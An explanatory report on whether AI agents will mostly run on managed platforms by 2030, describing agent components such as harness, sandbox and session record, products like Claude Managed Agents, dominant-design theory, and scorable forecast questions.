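# Forecasting whether AI agents will mostly run on managed platforms

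## The parts of an AI agent and where each can run

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and reads the results. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent repairing a program can search the code, change it, run the tests and try again when they fail, sometimes for hours without supervision. Besides the model, this requires a program that keeps calling the model, a computer to run the code it writes, a place to store passwords and a log.

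A company can rent all of these parts from a provider, run them all itself, or do some of each. A part is managed if a provider operates it as a service, and self-hosted if the user or the user's organisation operates it on machines they control, whether owned or rented. A self-hosted part is local if it runs on the user's own device or premises. In late 2026 companies can choose any of the main combinations, and it is an open question which one most agents will use by the end of 2030.

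### One bug, followed through the system

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and an engineer hands the ticket to an agent.

The model chooses what the agent does next. It takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file by itself. It can only return a request, such as a search of the code for every place that submits a payment. When Anthropic opened its Claude models to developers in 2023, the product simply returned a completion for each prompt and developers built the rest, as two of its engineers recall in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). The maker of a model can run it, and so can a cloud company that hosts it by agreement. InfoQ (2026) describes both arrangements for the same Claude models. Anthropic runs the Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, while AWS processes the customer's data on Amazon Bedrock, its own model service.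 If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

The harness is the program that calls the model, passes the model's chosen actions to tools and manages what text the model receives next. Here it sends the model the ticket, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a search request, and the harness passes it to the search tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After enough rounds, the text exceeds the model's input limit, and the harness has to trim or summarise it. A provider can operate the harness, or the customer can, using its own code or a kit from a model maker.

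The search runs in the sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's code and commands. The agent works there on a copy of the shop's code. It writes a test that reproduces the double charge, edits a file and reruns the test. Isolation limits the damage if the code is wrong or if somebody has planted text in the ticket to steer the model (a prompt injection). The provider, the customer or a specialist such as Cloudflare, Daytona or Modal can run the sandbox.

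The session record is the stored log of the agent's model calls, tool calls and results. A manager can check it later to find out, for example, why the agent changed the refund code. Whoever runs the harness usually keeps the record.

To deliver the fix, the agent pushes it to the company's code host, which requires a credential, in this case a token proving that the agent has permission to write there. A provider can hold credentials in a vault, or the customer can keep them in its own secrets manager. The agent also uses other outside services, including the ticket tracker, the registry that supplies software packages and perhaps the payments database. Whoever already ran these services, including the code host, usually continues to run them. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for presenting a service to a model as a tool.

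### Four arrangements

Six parts with two or three possible operators each would give dozens of combinations. Four cover nearly all of what companies actually deploy.

| Arrangement | Model | Harness and session record | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully managed | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Split | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Self-hosted harness | Provider | Customer | Customer |
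| Fully self-hosted | Customer, with an open-weight model | Customer | Customer |

A self-hosted harness that calls a provider's model is, strictly speaking, also a mixture. It has its own name because everything else passes through the harness, and moving it changes far more than moving the sandbox does.

This report classifies each part of an agent by who operates it, not by where the machine is or who wrote the software. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026, customers of AWS AI Factories can have Claude models running in their own data centres. The customer supplies only space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment, so the model is still managed. By contrast, a sandbox that a company rents from Cloudflare, in its own account and under its own network rules, counts as the customer's. If the agent's harness runs at Anthropic,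 the deployment is split.

### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic's hosted service is a good example to examine in detail because it began as fully managed in April 2026 and was offered in three of the four arrangements by December.

Claude Managed Agents opened as a public beta on 8 April. Developers define an agent's task, tools and limits, and Anthropic runs the agent. The launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, set the price at the usual rates for model use plus $0.08 per hour of active running time, so an agent running continuously for 30 days would add $57.60 to its model bill. Early customers included Notion, Asana, Rakuten and Sentry. Anthropic also reported that, in internal tests, the service raised success on generating structured files by up to 10 percentage points. The comparison was with a standard prompting loop, so a company with its own well-tuned harness would probably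 gain less.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), an engineering post published the same day, explains the design. The engineers first put the harness, sandbox and session record together in one container, a sealed package of software that runs as a unit. When a container failed, the session was lost. When one hung, an engineer had to open a shell inside it to find out why, which was rarely acceptable because the container often held customer data. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their private networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's harness themselves.

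So the engineers separated the model and its harness (the "brain") from the sandbox and other tools (the "hands"), and put the session record outside both so that the job's history survives if either fails. The harness calls a sandbox as it would any other tool, by sending a name and an input and getting back a string of text. If the sandbox fails during the double-charge repair, the harness receives an error and passes it to the model, which can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one reads the session record and resumes from the last event.

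Security was another reason. In the single container, code that the model had written ran beside the company's credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its environment to expose them. In the new design, a token for the code host goes into the repository's connection settings when the sandbox starts, so the agent can push code without handling the token. Tokens for MCP services stay in a vault, and a proxy outside the sandbox attaches them to each request. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that Anthropic promises the proxy only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", which leaves customers to check any other service the agent can reach.

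The separation also made agents faster to start. Previously, every session waited for a container to boot and copy the code, even if the agent never needed to run anything. Now the model starts at once, and the harness requests a sandbox only when there is work for it. Anthropic reports that the median time to the first token (the first fragment of the model's response) fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile (the slow cases) by over 90%. These figures don't quite make a case for managed services, because the baseline is Anthropic's own earlier design and a company that runs its own harness can make the same separation. They also don't measure how long a whole job takes, and a job such as a bug fix still needs the sandbox at some point.

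The better argument for renting a harness is that it spares a company the upkeep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the context periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the workaround became unnecessary. Anthropic sells a managed harness and benefits from this argument, but companies that maintain their own do face some of this work with every new model.

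### What moved to the customer, and when

On 19 May 2026, Anthropic released self-hosted sandboxes in public beta and MCP tunnels in a more restricted research preview (*New in Claude Managed Agents*).

With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer runs a small program called a worker on its own machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the documentation page, sets out the sequence:

1. The customer starts a session, and Anthropic places it in a queue.
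2. The worker claims the session and downloads copies of the agent's skills (packaged instructions) and memory.
3. Claude, still running on Anthropic's side, requests a tool call. The worker executes it locally and posts the result back.
4. The exchange repeats until the job ends.

Four things moved: command execution, the files the agent works on, the network traffic its code generates, and the choice of how much computing power to give it. Anthropic kept the harness, the session record, the stored skills and memory, and the handling of credentials.

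The repository as a whole stays inside the customer's perimeter, but tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic so that the model can decide what to do next. When the agent opens the shop's payment code, those lines are sent too. The announcement's claim that files and repositories would not leave the perimeter is therefore only partly true. Customers also have to put the code in their sandbox themselves, because Anthropic's service will not load a GitHub repository there.

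MCP tunnels let an agent use a company's internal database or ticket system without the company opening its firewall. A gateway inside the company's network makes a single outbound connection to Anthropic, which the agent uses to reach those systems. The tunnels work with either kind of sandbox.

Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a larger move on 12 November: a private beta in which customers run the server that contains the harness, a database for the session record, and the workers. They also keep the credentials. Only the model remains with a provider, which the customer chooses from Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, compared the documentation with the headline and objected that every model call still sends file contents and command output outside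 the perimeter. The objection is right, and it is also why this version belongs under self-hosted harness. Because the product has "Managed" in its name, counting deployments by product name would misstate the mix of managed and self-hosted agents.

*What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report from The New Stack that customers who self-host must act on a flagged safety risk in the software within eight hours.

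On 1 December, AWS released a preview of its own version of Claude Managed Agents on Bedrock. According to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS operates the service while the agent's tools and code run in the customer's AWS account. This is a split deployment, with AWS in the role Anthropic otherwise has. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* still lists the service as a beta on every platform that offers it.

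### The other products in late 2026

OpenAI launched a rival service, the Agents API, on 10 September 2026. It gives developers a managed version of the harness behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI divides the work much as Anthropic does. It handles sessions, orchestration and recovery, while developers choose the execution environment (*Agents API* documentation), so the service supports both fully managed and split deployments.

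Amazon's general-purpose service, Bedrock AgentCore, came before its Claude service. It provides a place to run agents, along with identity management, a browser, a code sandbox and monitoring. It works with any model and any agent framework, according to *亚马逊云科技Amazon Bedrock AgentCore在中国区域上线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 on the service's launch in AWS's two mainland China regions on 29 September. A customer can write its own harness and have Amazon run it on AgentCore, in which case the harness counts as managed under the operator test.

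Google competes through Gemini Enterprise. CData's *Claude Managed Agents* described it in May as a platform where a company's staff can create, share and run agents, with administrators controlling access. Microsoft competes through Foundry, its cloud platform for models and agents. Both companies also sell access to Claude, so they can supply the model to a customer who runs the harness elsewhere.

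The model makers also provide tools for running the harness outside their managed services. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (April 2026) introduced an updated kit for developers who want to run the harness in their own software. Anthropic's Agent SDK serves the same purpose, using components of its coding tool, Claude Code. Many programmers run Claude Code on a laptop, where the harness runs locally and calls a model hosted elsewhere.

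OpenClaw is the best-known agent that people install and run for themselves. *Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a comparison from Tiny Core Studios, notes that users run it on anything from a Mac Mini to a rented virtual server. In April, Remote OpenClaw, a vendor's blog with an interest in the matter, recommended OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, a similar program from the AI company Nous Research, to anyone who wanted models other than Claude. Both programs fit more than one arrangement. An OpenClaw installation that calls GPT or Claude over the internet is a self-hosted harness, but it becomes fully self-hosted once its owner connects it to an open-weight model on the owner's machine.

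At least one company has moved from self-hosted to managed agents. Every, a media and software firm, ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines, and its engineers kept having to fix crashes and renew expired logins. By October it had switched to Claude Managed Agents, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). But this is one small team that wanted a single shared assistant, which suits a hosted service. Over the same months, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction by letting customers run first the sandbox and then the harness themselves, presumably because large customers asked. Neither direction is a trend yet, because product launches show very little about what companies actually run.

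The mix matters for oversight because whoever operates the harness and keeps the session record is usually best placed to see what an agent did and to stop it. Claude Managed Agents is eight months old, which is far too short a time to establish a growth curve. But companies have faced much the same choice with email, web hosting and storage, and there are decades of data on how quickly users moved to managed services and how many never did.

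## Defining what would count as convergence

"Will managed agents win?" is too vague a question for those decades of data to answer, because two forecasters could look at the same figures in 2030 and each claim to have been right. One would point to the number of companies that rent an agent service, the other to the amount of work agents do on companies' own machines. A judge can score the question only if it specifies in advance what will be measured, where and when, and which result counts as yes.

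Scholars of technology use the term "dominant design" for a configuration that wins most of a market and that competitors must then follow. They disagree about when one exists, and the points they dispute are a reasonable list of what a forecast question has to settle.

### Rival definitions of a dominant design

William Abernathy and James Utterback introduced the idea of a dominant design in 1978, after studying the car industry. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) summarises Abernathy's version as a series of steps. A design appears that suits a broad class of users, usually by combining features that earlier products introduced separately. It takes a significant share of the market, and competitors then have to copy it or leave. Abernathy expected such a design to spread through almost the whole industry.

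"Almost the whole industry" is a demanding threshold, and it doesn't specify a percentage. The imitation half of the test is too easy to meet, because sellers can copy each other before many customers have bought anything. OpenAI launched its managed service five months after Anthropic's, and AWS followed in December, so managed agents might already look dominant if judged on imitation alone.

In Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman's 1990 definition, a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, must account for over 50% of new product sales (or of new installations, for a production process) and then hold a 50% share for at least four years. This is the easiest of the definitions to score.

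Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, instead define a dominant design as a set of core design concepts, each embodied in a component, and an architecture that joins the components. In cars, it included the gasoline engine, the transmission and drive train between engine and wheels, and the mounting of the engine on a frame instead of the axles. Once the industry had accepted this design, engineers stopped reconsidering the gasoline engine each time they designed a car. The equivalent for agents would be companies starting new projects without discussing who should run the harness. That would be good evidence of convergence, but it is hard to express as a percentage.

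Murmann and Frenken base their own definition on a product's core components, those with high pleiotropy. They borrow this term from genetics for the number of a product's functions that a component affects. If a car's engine affects both speed and safety while its tyres affect only safety, the engine has higher pleiotropy, and changing it is riskier because improving one function may worsen the other. A dominant design exists when the majority of designs use the same technology for the high-pleiotropy components, however much the rest varies. They use "majority" loosely, allowing thresholds of 50, 40, 30 or even 20%, or an index of variety, and prefer to treat dominance as a matter of degree.

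van de Kaa and de Vries (2014), in *Factors for winning format battles*, set a lower bar for technical formats such as USB. A format is dominant if it has the largest share of new products for a certain time. If three formats split a market 40, 35 and 25, the leader passes this test and fails Anderson and Tushman's.

These definitions all concern how a product is built, but the forecast is about who operates it. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) finds that three agent harnesses have converged on one architecture, partly because the projects copied one another and reused each other's code. Yet the users of one of them, Deep Agents, embed agents in products, while the typical user of another, Pi, is a person at a terminal. Even if every harness had the same design, the share of agents running on managed platforms could be anything from 0 to 100%. A forecaster can therefore borrow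 the tests in this literature (a threshold, a duration, a focus on core components) but has to apply them to operators.

### Can anyone recognise dominance as it happens?

Anderson and Tushman hold that people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect. Murmann and Frenken contrast this view with that of Utterback and Fernando Suarez, but the two pairs may disagree less than this suggests. According to Masuda and Haruyama (2024), Utterback doubted in 1994 that anyone could recognise a dominant design except in retrospect.

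Masuda and Haruyama think analysts can do better, and they tested their method on projectors. They sorted Japanese patent applications into product inventions and process inventions, and took the point where the two curves crossed as the forecast date. For comparison, they examined more than 300 office and classroom projectors that Epson, NEC and Hitachi launched between 2000 and 2017. A feature such as a connector met their threshold once 80% of new models had it. HDMI sockets reached that share in 2011 and USB type-A sockets in 2013.

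They picked projectors because the market was mature and they assumed a dominant design had already emerged, but a forecaster in 2026 doesn't know whether the market for agents will ever have one. Patents would also be little help with agents, since patent offices generally publish applications only after 18 months, and a patent on a harness doesn't show who will run it.

If a dozen agent start-ups closed in 2027, that would be weak evidence about which arrangement was winning. A dominant design is supposed to set off a shakeout, but Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* that exits often rise long before one emerges, because an unexpectedly popular product puts its rivals in difficulty.

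The four-year rule avoids this guesswork by waiting. In the early 1980s, companies that wanted to connect terminals and computers could buy a local area network (LAN) or a data PBX, a switch that worked somewhat like a telephone exchange. LANs had about 58% of combined sales in 1982 and more than half in every later year to 1988, according to revenue figures in History of Computer Communications' *Appendix A*. Someone applying the rule from 1982 would have declared LANs the winner at the start of 1986, and the same history describes the contest as over by 1986. The rule would have identified the right winner, but betting on the 1982 leader would have done so four years sooner.

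A design that passes the test can also lose its dominance later. Murmann and Frenken's survey of the literature lists a dominant design for aircraft only from 1933 to 1942, and for motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Both products' designs later became more varied as the products took on more uses.

For agents, the four-year wait takes up the entire forecast period. If managed agents passed 50% of new deployments in December 2026, they would not meet the rule until December 2030, and any later crossing would miss the deadline. A forecast that uses both the rule and the 2030 deadline is therefore mostly about whether managed agents already have a majority. A better main question is what share they will have in 2030, which can be scored whether or not historians later agree that it amounted to a dominant design. The four-year test can remain as a separate, harder question.

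### Which part, and at what level of detail

Suppose that in 2030, 25% of agents are fully managed, 20% are split, 35% have a self-hosted harness that calls a provider's model, and 20% are fully self-hosted. Providers would then operate the model for 80% of agents, the harness for 45%, and the sandbox for 25%. The claim that most agents are managed would be true only if "managed" referred to the model rather than the harness or sandbox.

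Agent designs have also converged unevenly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents on 12 dimensions. The agents have converged on the same kinds of tools (reading, searching, editing and running code), and those built for benchmarks have converged on Docker containers for isolation. But they use seven different strategies for shortening the text they give the model when it grows too long.

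The harness is the best part to ask about because the other parts all work through it, which makes it a core component in Murmann and Frenken's sense, and because it matters most for oversight. The drawback is that the question does not distinguish fully managed deployments from split ones. That difference is real, so the scoring has to account for it.

The level of detail matters almost as much. Abernathy could say that the internal combustion engine became the dominant motor for cars in 1902 and that the V-8 became the dominant engine in the 1930s, because the V-8 is a type of internal combustion engine. Murmann and Frenken point out that any two products can count as the same or different depending on how finely they are described. They recommend stating what would count one level coarser and one level finer than the chosen level. For agents, the chosen level can be "a provider operates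 the harness". One level coarser would be "the agent depends on some rented service", which covers all but the most self-sufficient installations. One level finer would be "the agent runs on a named product", such as Claude Managed Agents. A market could easily converge at the middle level without converging on a product.

Calendar years are a reasonable compromise for measuring convergence. Monthly readings would jump with every product launch, while a three-year moving average, which Masuda and Haruyama used for projectors, would blur most of the period to 2030.

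### New deployments or everything in use

Anderson and Tushman count new sales. The alternative is to count the installed base, meaning everything in use at a given time, which changes more slowly. In a market with 1,000 self-hosted agents, for example, companies might add 250 agents a year, 60% of them managed, and retire none. After four years there would be 2,000 agents, of which 600 were managed. Managed agents would pass the four-year test on new deployments while making up only 30% of the installed base.

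The gap between new deployments and the installed base shrinks if companies replace agents often. If they rebuilt all of them every year, the two would be nearly the same. New deployments better indicate where the market is heading, but regulators and security teams have to deal with the installed base today.

A company that moves an existing agent from its own servers to a provider, or from a provider to its own servers, has made a new choice, so it makes sense to count either move as a new deployment.

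### The unit

The choice of unit can reverse the answer. Imagine 100 organisations, each of which uses only one arrangement:

| Arrangement | Organisations | Tasks a day for each | Total tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Self-hosted | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |

Managed deployment accounts for 80% of the organisations but only about 17% of the tasks. A survey of companies would therefore show a large majority for managed agents, even though a provider that could see everything on managed platforms would miss about five in six tasks.

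The two measures also respond to different events. If eight of the heavy users switched to a managed service, its share of tasks would rise from 17% to 50%, while its share of organisations would only rise from 80% to 88%. It would take 320 additional light users to raise the share of tasks by the same amount. Large users have little effect on a count of organisations, and they are also the ones with the staff to run their own harness.

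Other units also have problems. The number of agents depends on how people set them up, since one company may assign fifty duties to a single agent while another uses a separate agent for each. Counting tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter model use, gives a long code repair far more weight than a short email, though that may suit a forecast of computing demand. Spending is the most misleading unit for this purpose. A company pays for the model whether it rents the harness or runs its own, and the rest of the cost appears as a platform fee if it rents and as engineers' salaries if it doesn't.

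Organisations are the easiest unit to survey, and tasks are closer to what matters for oversight. A forecast should cover both.

### Market and date

Murmann and Frenken ask researchers to state the regions and industries they cover, and for agents that scope could determine the result. Including hobbyists would add people who run OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, and including China would add a market with different providers. Within companies, a programmer who starts Claude Code on a laptop is using a self-hosted harness, and a salesperson who clicks an agent button in the company's customer database is using a managed one, though neither company may ever have decided where its agents should run. A question about companies' choices should therefore exclude both uses, while one about where agents do their work has to include them.

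The question needs to specify both the period measured and the date the result is due. Most figures for 2030 will appear in 2031, so a question that closed on 31 December 2030 would close before they were available.

### Convergence without concentration, and the reverse

Convergence means that most agents run in the same way, whereas concentration means that a few firms do most of the business. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, so a monopoly scores 1 and twenty equal firms score 0.05.

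Convergence on managed harnesses is distinct from concentration among providers. If providers operated 90% of harnesses in 2030 and twenty equal providers shared the work, the market would have converged without concentrating. If providers operated only 30% of harnesses, but one company ran all of them and also supplied the model to most self-hosted agents, the market would be highly concentrated but would not have converged on managed harnesses. The AWS version of Claude Managed Agents shows the difference on a small scale. Each customer who chooses it over self-hosting adds to the managed share, but AWS, rather than Anthropic, gets the business of operating the harness.

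Murmann and Frenken suggest the Herfindahl index as a measure of how varied designs are, so it can measure concentration among arrangements as well as among firms. Four equally common arrangements score 0.25. If one has 85% and the others 5% each, the score is 0.73. The score for arrangements should be kept separate from the score for firms, because a regulator deciding how many companies to inspect needs the one for firms.

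### Three questions a judge could score

All three cover organisations with at least 100 employees in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

1. Of the organisations that put at least one new AI agent into service during 2030, will more than 50% have a provider operating the harness for most of those new agents?
2. Will the share in question 1, measured in the same way for each year, exceed 50% in all of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030?
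3. Of all the tasks that AI agents carry out for these organisations in the last quarter of 2030, will more than 50% run on a harness that a provider operates?

Questions 1 and 2 count only agents that the organisation has set up for recurring work, with their own instructions, tools and permissions. They exclude coding tools that employees start for themselves and agents built into other software, but question 3 includes both. A task is one job, from the first instruction until it produces a result or is abandoned, however many model calls it takes.

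Split deployments need their own rule. Van de Kaa and de Vries count a product that supports two formats towards both, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. That works for finding the largest share, but it allows both sides to pass a 50% threshold. If 60% of deployments were split, 20% fully managed and 20% self-hosted, each side would have 80%. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) handles a similar problem better by assigning each software project to the pattern that best explains its main commitments and recording borderline cases as hybrids.

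In this forecast, a deployment's category depends on who operates the harness, so a split deployment counts as managed. The judge publishes the split share separately. If 35% were fully managed and 20% split, the answer would be yes at 55%, with a note that the yes depends on counting split deployments as managed.

The same rule covers most other hard-to-classify cases. For example, a company's own harness on AgentCore counts as managed, while the version of Claude Managed Agents that customers run themselves counts as self-hosted. If an organisation's new agents are split equally between the two categories, the organisation counts as half managed and half self-hosted.

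Questions 1 and 2 need a survey that asks, in plain words, who runs the software that calls the model and carries out its requests. The survey should have at least 1,000 respondents, not all drawn from one provider's customer list. For question 2, it has to be repeated every year, starting with 2027. Question 3 needs usage logs, or a survey that weights each answer by the number of tasks, and its result will be the roughest of the three. The judge should go by the published estimate, however close it is to 50%. If no suitable figures appear by the end of 2031, the judge should void the question rather than score it as a no.

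Question 2 can have the answer yes only if question 1 does, so a forecaster who gives question 2 the higher probability has made a mistake. The answer to question 3 doesn't depend on the others in this way. If the numbers were like those of the 100 organisations, the right forecast would be a confident yes to question 1 and a confident no to question 3.

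## Judging whether a dominant design should be expected

Many markets never settle on one design, so before fitting growth curves, it helps to ask whether there is a reason to expect the agent market to do so. Murmann and Frenken reviewed the empirical studies of dominant designs and sorted their explanations into five types: the best technical compromise, economies of scale, network effects, strategic action by firms, and negotiation among interested parties. Each works differently, so a forecaster needs to check separately whether it applies to the choice between a managed harness and a self-hosted one.

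### Five causes, tested on agents

A design can become dominant because it is the best technical compromise between conflicting things that customers want. It does well enough on all of them that rivals have to copy it. Hard disk drives are an example in Murmann and Frenken's review. Researchers counted how many of each year's models had five features, including built-in control electronics and fixed discs instead of removable packs. Designers came to see that this architecture performed better, and eventually all users adopted it.

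The main conflict for agents is between convenience and control, and the obvious compromise is a split deployment. This forecast counts split deployments as managed, so this cause favours managed agents, but only weakly. Anthropic's November release let customers run the harness as well, which suggests that a split deployment did not satisfy some companies.

With economies of scale, each unit gets cheaper as volume grows, so whichever design takes an early lead can undercut the others and extend its lead. In their review, Murmann and Frenken say this is why most helicopters came to have two turboshaft engines and a single rotor, as successful firms scaled up their own design until it dominated its niche.

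Economies of scale are the best of the five arguments for managed agents. A provider can spread the work of adapting a harness to each new model across all its customers. Companies that self-host can share some of that work by using open-source harnesses. DeepSeek's harness, for instance, takes its catalogue of model providers directly from Pi, a harness by two independent engineers. But open-source code doesn't restart crashed agents or renew expired logins, and that work drove Every to a managed service. A company with thousands of agents can spread these chores over far more agents than a company with three. Economies of scale should therefore raise the share of organisations that use managed agents more than the share of tasks that run on them.

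A technology has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible products. Network effects helped Ethernet become the standard for local area networks by the mid-1980s. Ethernet was an open standard that any manufacturer could adopt. The computer maker DEC backed it early, IBM was slow to develop an alternative, and the growing number of producers attracted venture capital.

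Where a harness runs has almost no direct network effect. An agent that repairs one shop's payment code does not get better when another shop rents the same service. There could be an indirect effect, with more customers attracting more makers of add-ons and the add-ons attracting more customers. This would help managed platforms if the add-ons worked only there. As long as add-ons follow a shared standard, self-hosted agents can also use them, and network effects favour neither side.

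Firms know that early leads can grow, so they try to create them through pricing, licensing and alliances. Sony's Betamax video recorders reached the market before JVC's VHS machines. JVC then licensed its format to many other electronics companies, and according to two of the studies in Murmann and Frenken's review, this was the main reason VHS won.

Model makers and cloud companies are plainly also manoeuvring over agents, but where they want the agents to run is less clear. A model maker earns money from model use whether the harness is on its own servers or the customer's. Anthropic lets AWS operate a version of Claude Managed Agents and lets customers run another version themselves. That looks more like JVC's licensing than an attempt to keep every agent on Anthropic's machines. Companies that mainly sell hosting have a stronger motive to favour managed agents. Strategic action could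 therefore move agents towards managed platforms or away from them, and a forecaster should watch providers' prices and restrictions instead of assuming either.

Finally, some products are too complex and expensive for a market to choose between designs by trial and error, so the interested parties negotiate. This is how flight simulators came to use digital computing and motion in six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about each). Companies are already negotiating about agents, but mostly about how the parts connect, which favours neither managed platforms nor self-hosting. Future agreements could affect where agents run. For example, self-hosting would increase if banks and their supervisors agreed that session records had to stay on the bank's own machines, and decrease if insurers covered only agents on approved platforms.

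It would be a mistake to just count how many of these causes favor a dominant design and how many don't. Sobota, Ortt and colleagues (2022), in *What's the tally?*, compared key papers on dominant designs with key papers on platforms and found no consensus on what causes a dominant design. One paper in their review argues that network effects are not even necessary, because a design can win by offering more performance for its price. For agents, economies of scale have the clearest direction of effect, but they apply mainly to smaller users.

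### Which products the theory covers

Scholars also disagree about where the theory holds, and Murmann and Frenken set out the positions. Anderson and Tushman apply it to any technology, as long as patents do not interfere with normal competition. Abernathy and Utterback had in mind products that combine many inputs and that firms can make in various ways. David Teece limits the theory to mass markets in which customers have fairly similar tastes. Richard Nelson also requires similar tastes, though not a mass market, and thinks the theory holds only for complex systems.

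Agents easily meet the complexity condition. They partly meet the mass-market condition, because small firms can buy a standard service while large ones may build their own.

The main difficulty is whether demand is uniform. Two companies may want the same work from a coding agent but disagree about where it should run, because one holds patient records and employs a security team and the other does neither. Demand is therefore much more uniform for what agents do than for who operates them, so dominant-design theory is better suited to predicting how firms will build agents than where agents will run.

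A more basic problem is that the theory may not apply to who operates a harness. Most of its evidence concerns goods that a manufacturer designs and sells, and in one paper Utterback and Suarez seem to confine it to manufacturing. Deciding who operates a harness is more like deciding whether to buy a service or do the work in-house. A company can decide differently for each of its agents and change its mind later. Similarly, gasoline engines became standard in cars without determining whether drivers would own their cars or hire them.

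### Why aircraft diverged and helicopters didn't

Even among manufactured goods, convergence does not always last. Koen Frenken, Murmann's co-author, had earlier compared four products with two colleagues. The study is Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter (1999), *Variety and niche creation in aircraft, helicopters, motorcycles and microcomputers*, and Murmann and Frenken summarise its results:

| Product | Basic design features compared | Dominant design | Explanation |
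|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6 | Only 1933–1942 | The range of uses kept growing |
| Motorcycles | 3 | Only 1937–1949 | The range of uses kept growing |
| Helicopters | 5 | Yes, variety fell | Economies of scale within a niche |
| Microcomputers | 7 | Yes, variety fell | Users needed compatible machines |

*Variety and economic development*, a related chapter by the same three authors, explains the difference between aircraft and helicopters. It uses data on aircraft from 1913 to 1984 and helicopters from 1940 to 1983, and measures variety in two ways. One is entropy, which depends on how evenly models are spread across designs. If *p* is the share of models with a given design, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all designs. Four equally common designs have an entropy of 2. If one design has 85% of the models and the other three have 5% each, entropy falls to about 0.85. The other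 measure, from the economist Martin Weitzman, takes account of how much the designs differ.

The variety of aircraft rose rapidly after the dominant design of the 1930s. One explanation is that technical progress kept widening the range of performance, which made room for more niches. A dominant design then emerged within each niche. Helicopter innovations hardly widened the range of performance. Aircraft already served the more demanding end of the market, so there was little money in improving helicopters to compete there.

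On this account, agents look more like aircraft. People are giving them more kinds of jobs, and an agent that answers routine customer emails may have little in common with one that works for hours on a bank's payment system. Each kind of job would probably end up with its own usual arrangement.

A forecaster who assumes separate niches has to predict which niches will grow, as well as what organisations in each will choose. Suppose that 60% of organisations are in lightly regulated niches, where 90% choose managed agents, and the other 40% are in niches where only 20% do. The overall managed share is then 62%. If organisations in the second group came to make up 60% of those deploying new agents, the overall share would fall to 48%, even if neither group changed its habits.

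Microcomputers are a difficult case for this argument because they also gained many uses but still converged on a dominant design. Buyers valued compatibility with other users' machines more than any benefit a more specialised design might have offered. Murmann and Frenken list the winning combination as the MS-DOS operating system (later Windows with Intel processors), a hard disk and a CD-ROM drive. So an increase in uses does not prevent convergence if users need compatibility strongly enough. For agents, the connection between the harness and its tools has to be compatible, but two companies can use the same connectors while running their harnesses in different places.

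### What the studies of agent software found

Three studies from 2026 examined whether harnesses are becoming more alike. All three relied mainly on reading source code and used AI tools to help find the relevant parts.

The largest, *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, covers 70 public projects from a list its author finalized on 23 March. Sixty-seven are open source. For the other three, the comparison uses public technical material or, in one case, leaked code. Human researchers checked the classifications against the evidence and reviewed a sample of 15 projects again, with 94% agreement before discussion.

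The study reports which designs projects use for subagents (helper agents that a main agent can start), memory, tools, isolation, audit and workflow control. No single design exceeds 50% in any of these areas. The most common way to manage tools, an internal registry, accounts for 34.3% of projects. These harnesses therefore had no dominant design in early 2026 by Anderson and Tushman's threshold. However, the categories are fairly narrow, and broader ones would produce some majorities. For example, 70% of the projects support subagents of some kind.

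*Inside the Scaffold* examines fewer systems in more depth. It covers 13 open-source coding agents, selected from 22 candidates and each studied at a fixed version. Seven use the same main control structure, a loop in which the model generates reasoning, calls a tool and receives the result. Five use a similar editing tool, which replaces one exact string of text with another. The study excludes Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it without readable source code. This is a serious gap for a forecast about companies, since commercial products may differ from open-source ones.

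*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* is the study with the strongest claim of convergence and the smallest sample. It follows the development of LangChain's Deep Agents and of Pi, then uses DeepSeek's harness, DSH, as a check. Deep Agents started with a great deal built in and has been removing it, including a planning component that used to be on by default. Pi started with very little and has been adding to it. They have met at a design with five elements:

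- a simple main loop on which none of the projects tries to compete
- a session record that the harness adds to instead of overwriting
- a catalogue of the quirks of different models
- instructions that the model loads only when it needs them
- defined places for attaching extensions

Deep Agents has only a weak version of the session record. DSH has all five elements, but it reuses Pi's code, so it is a poor independent test of the catalogue. Because one analyst examined three projects, the study is better evidence of the field's direction than of how far the field has gone.

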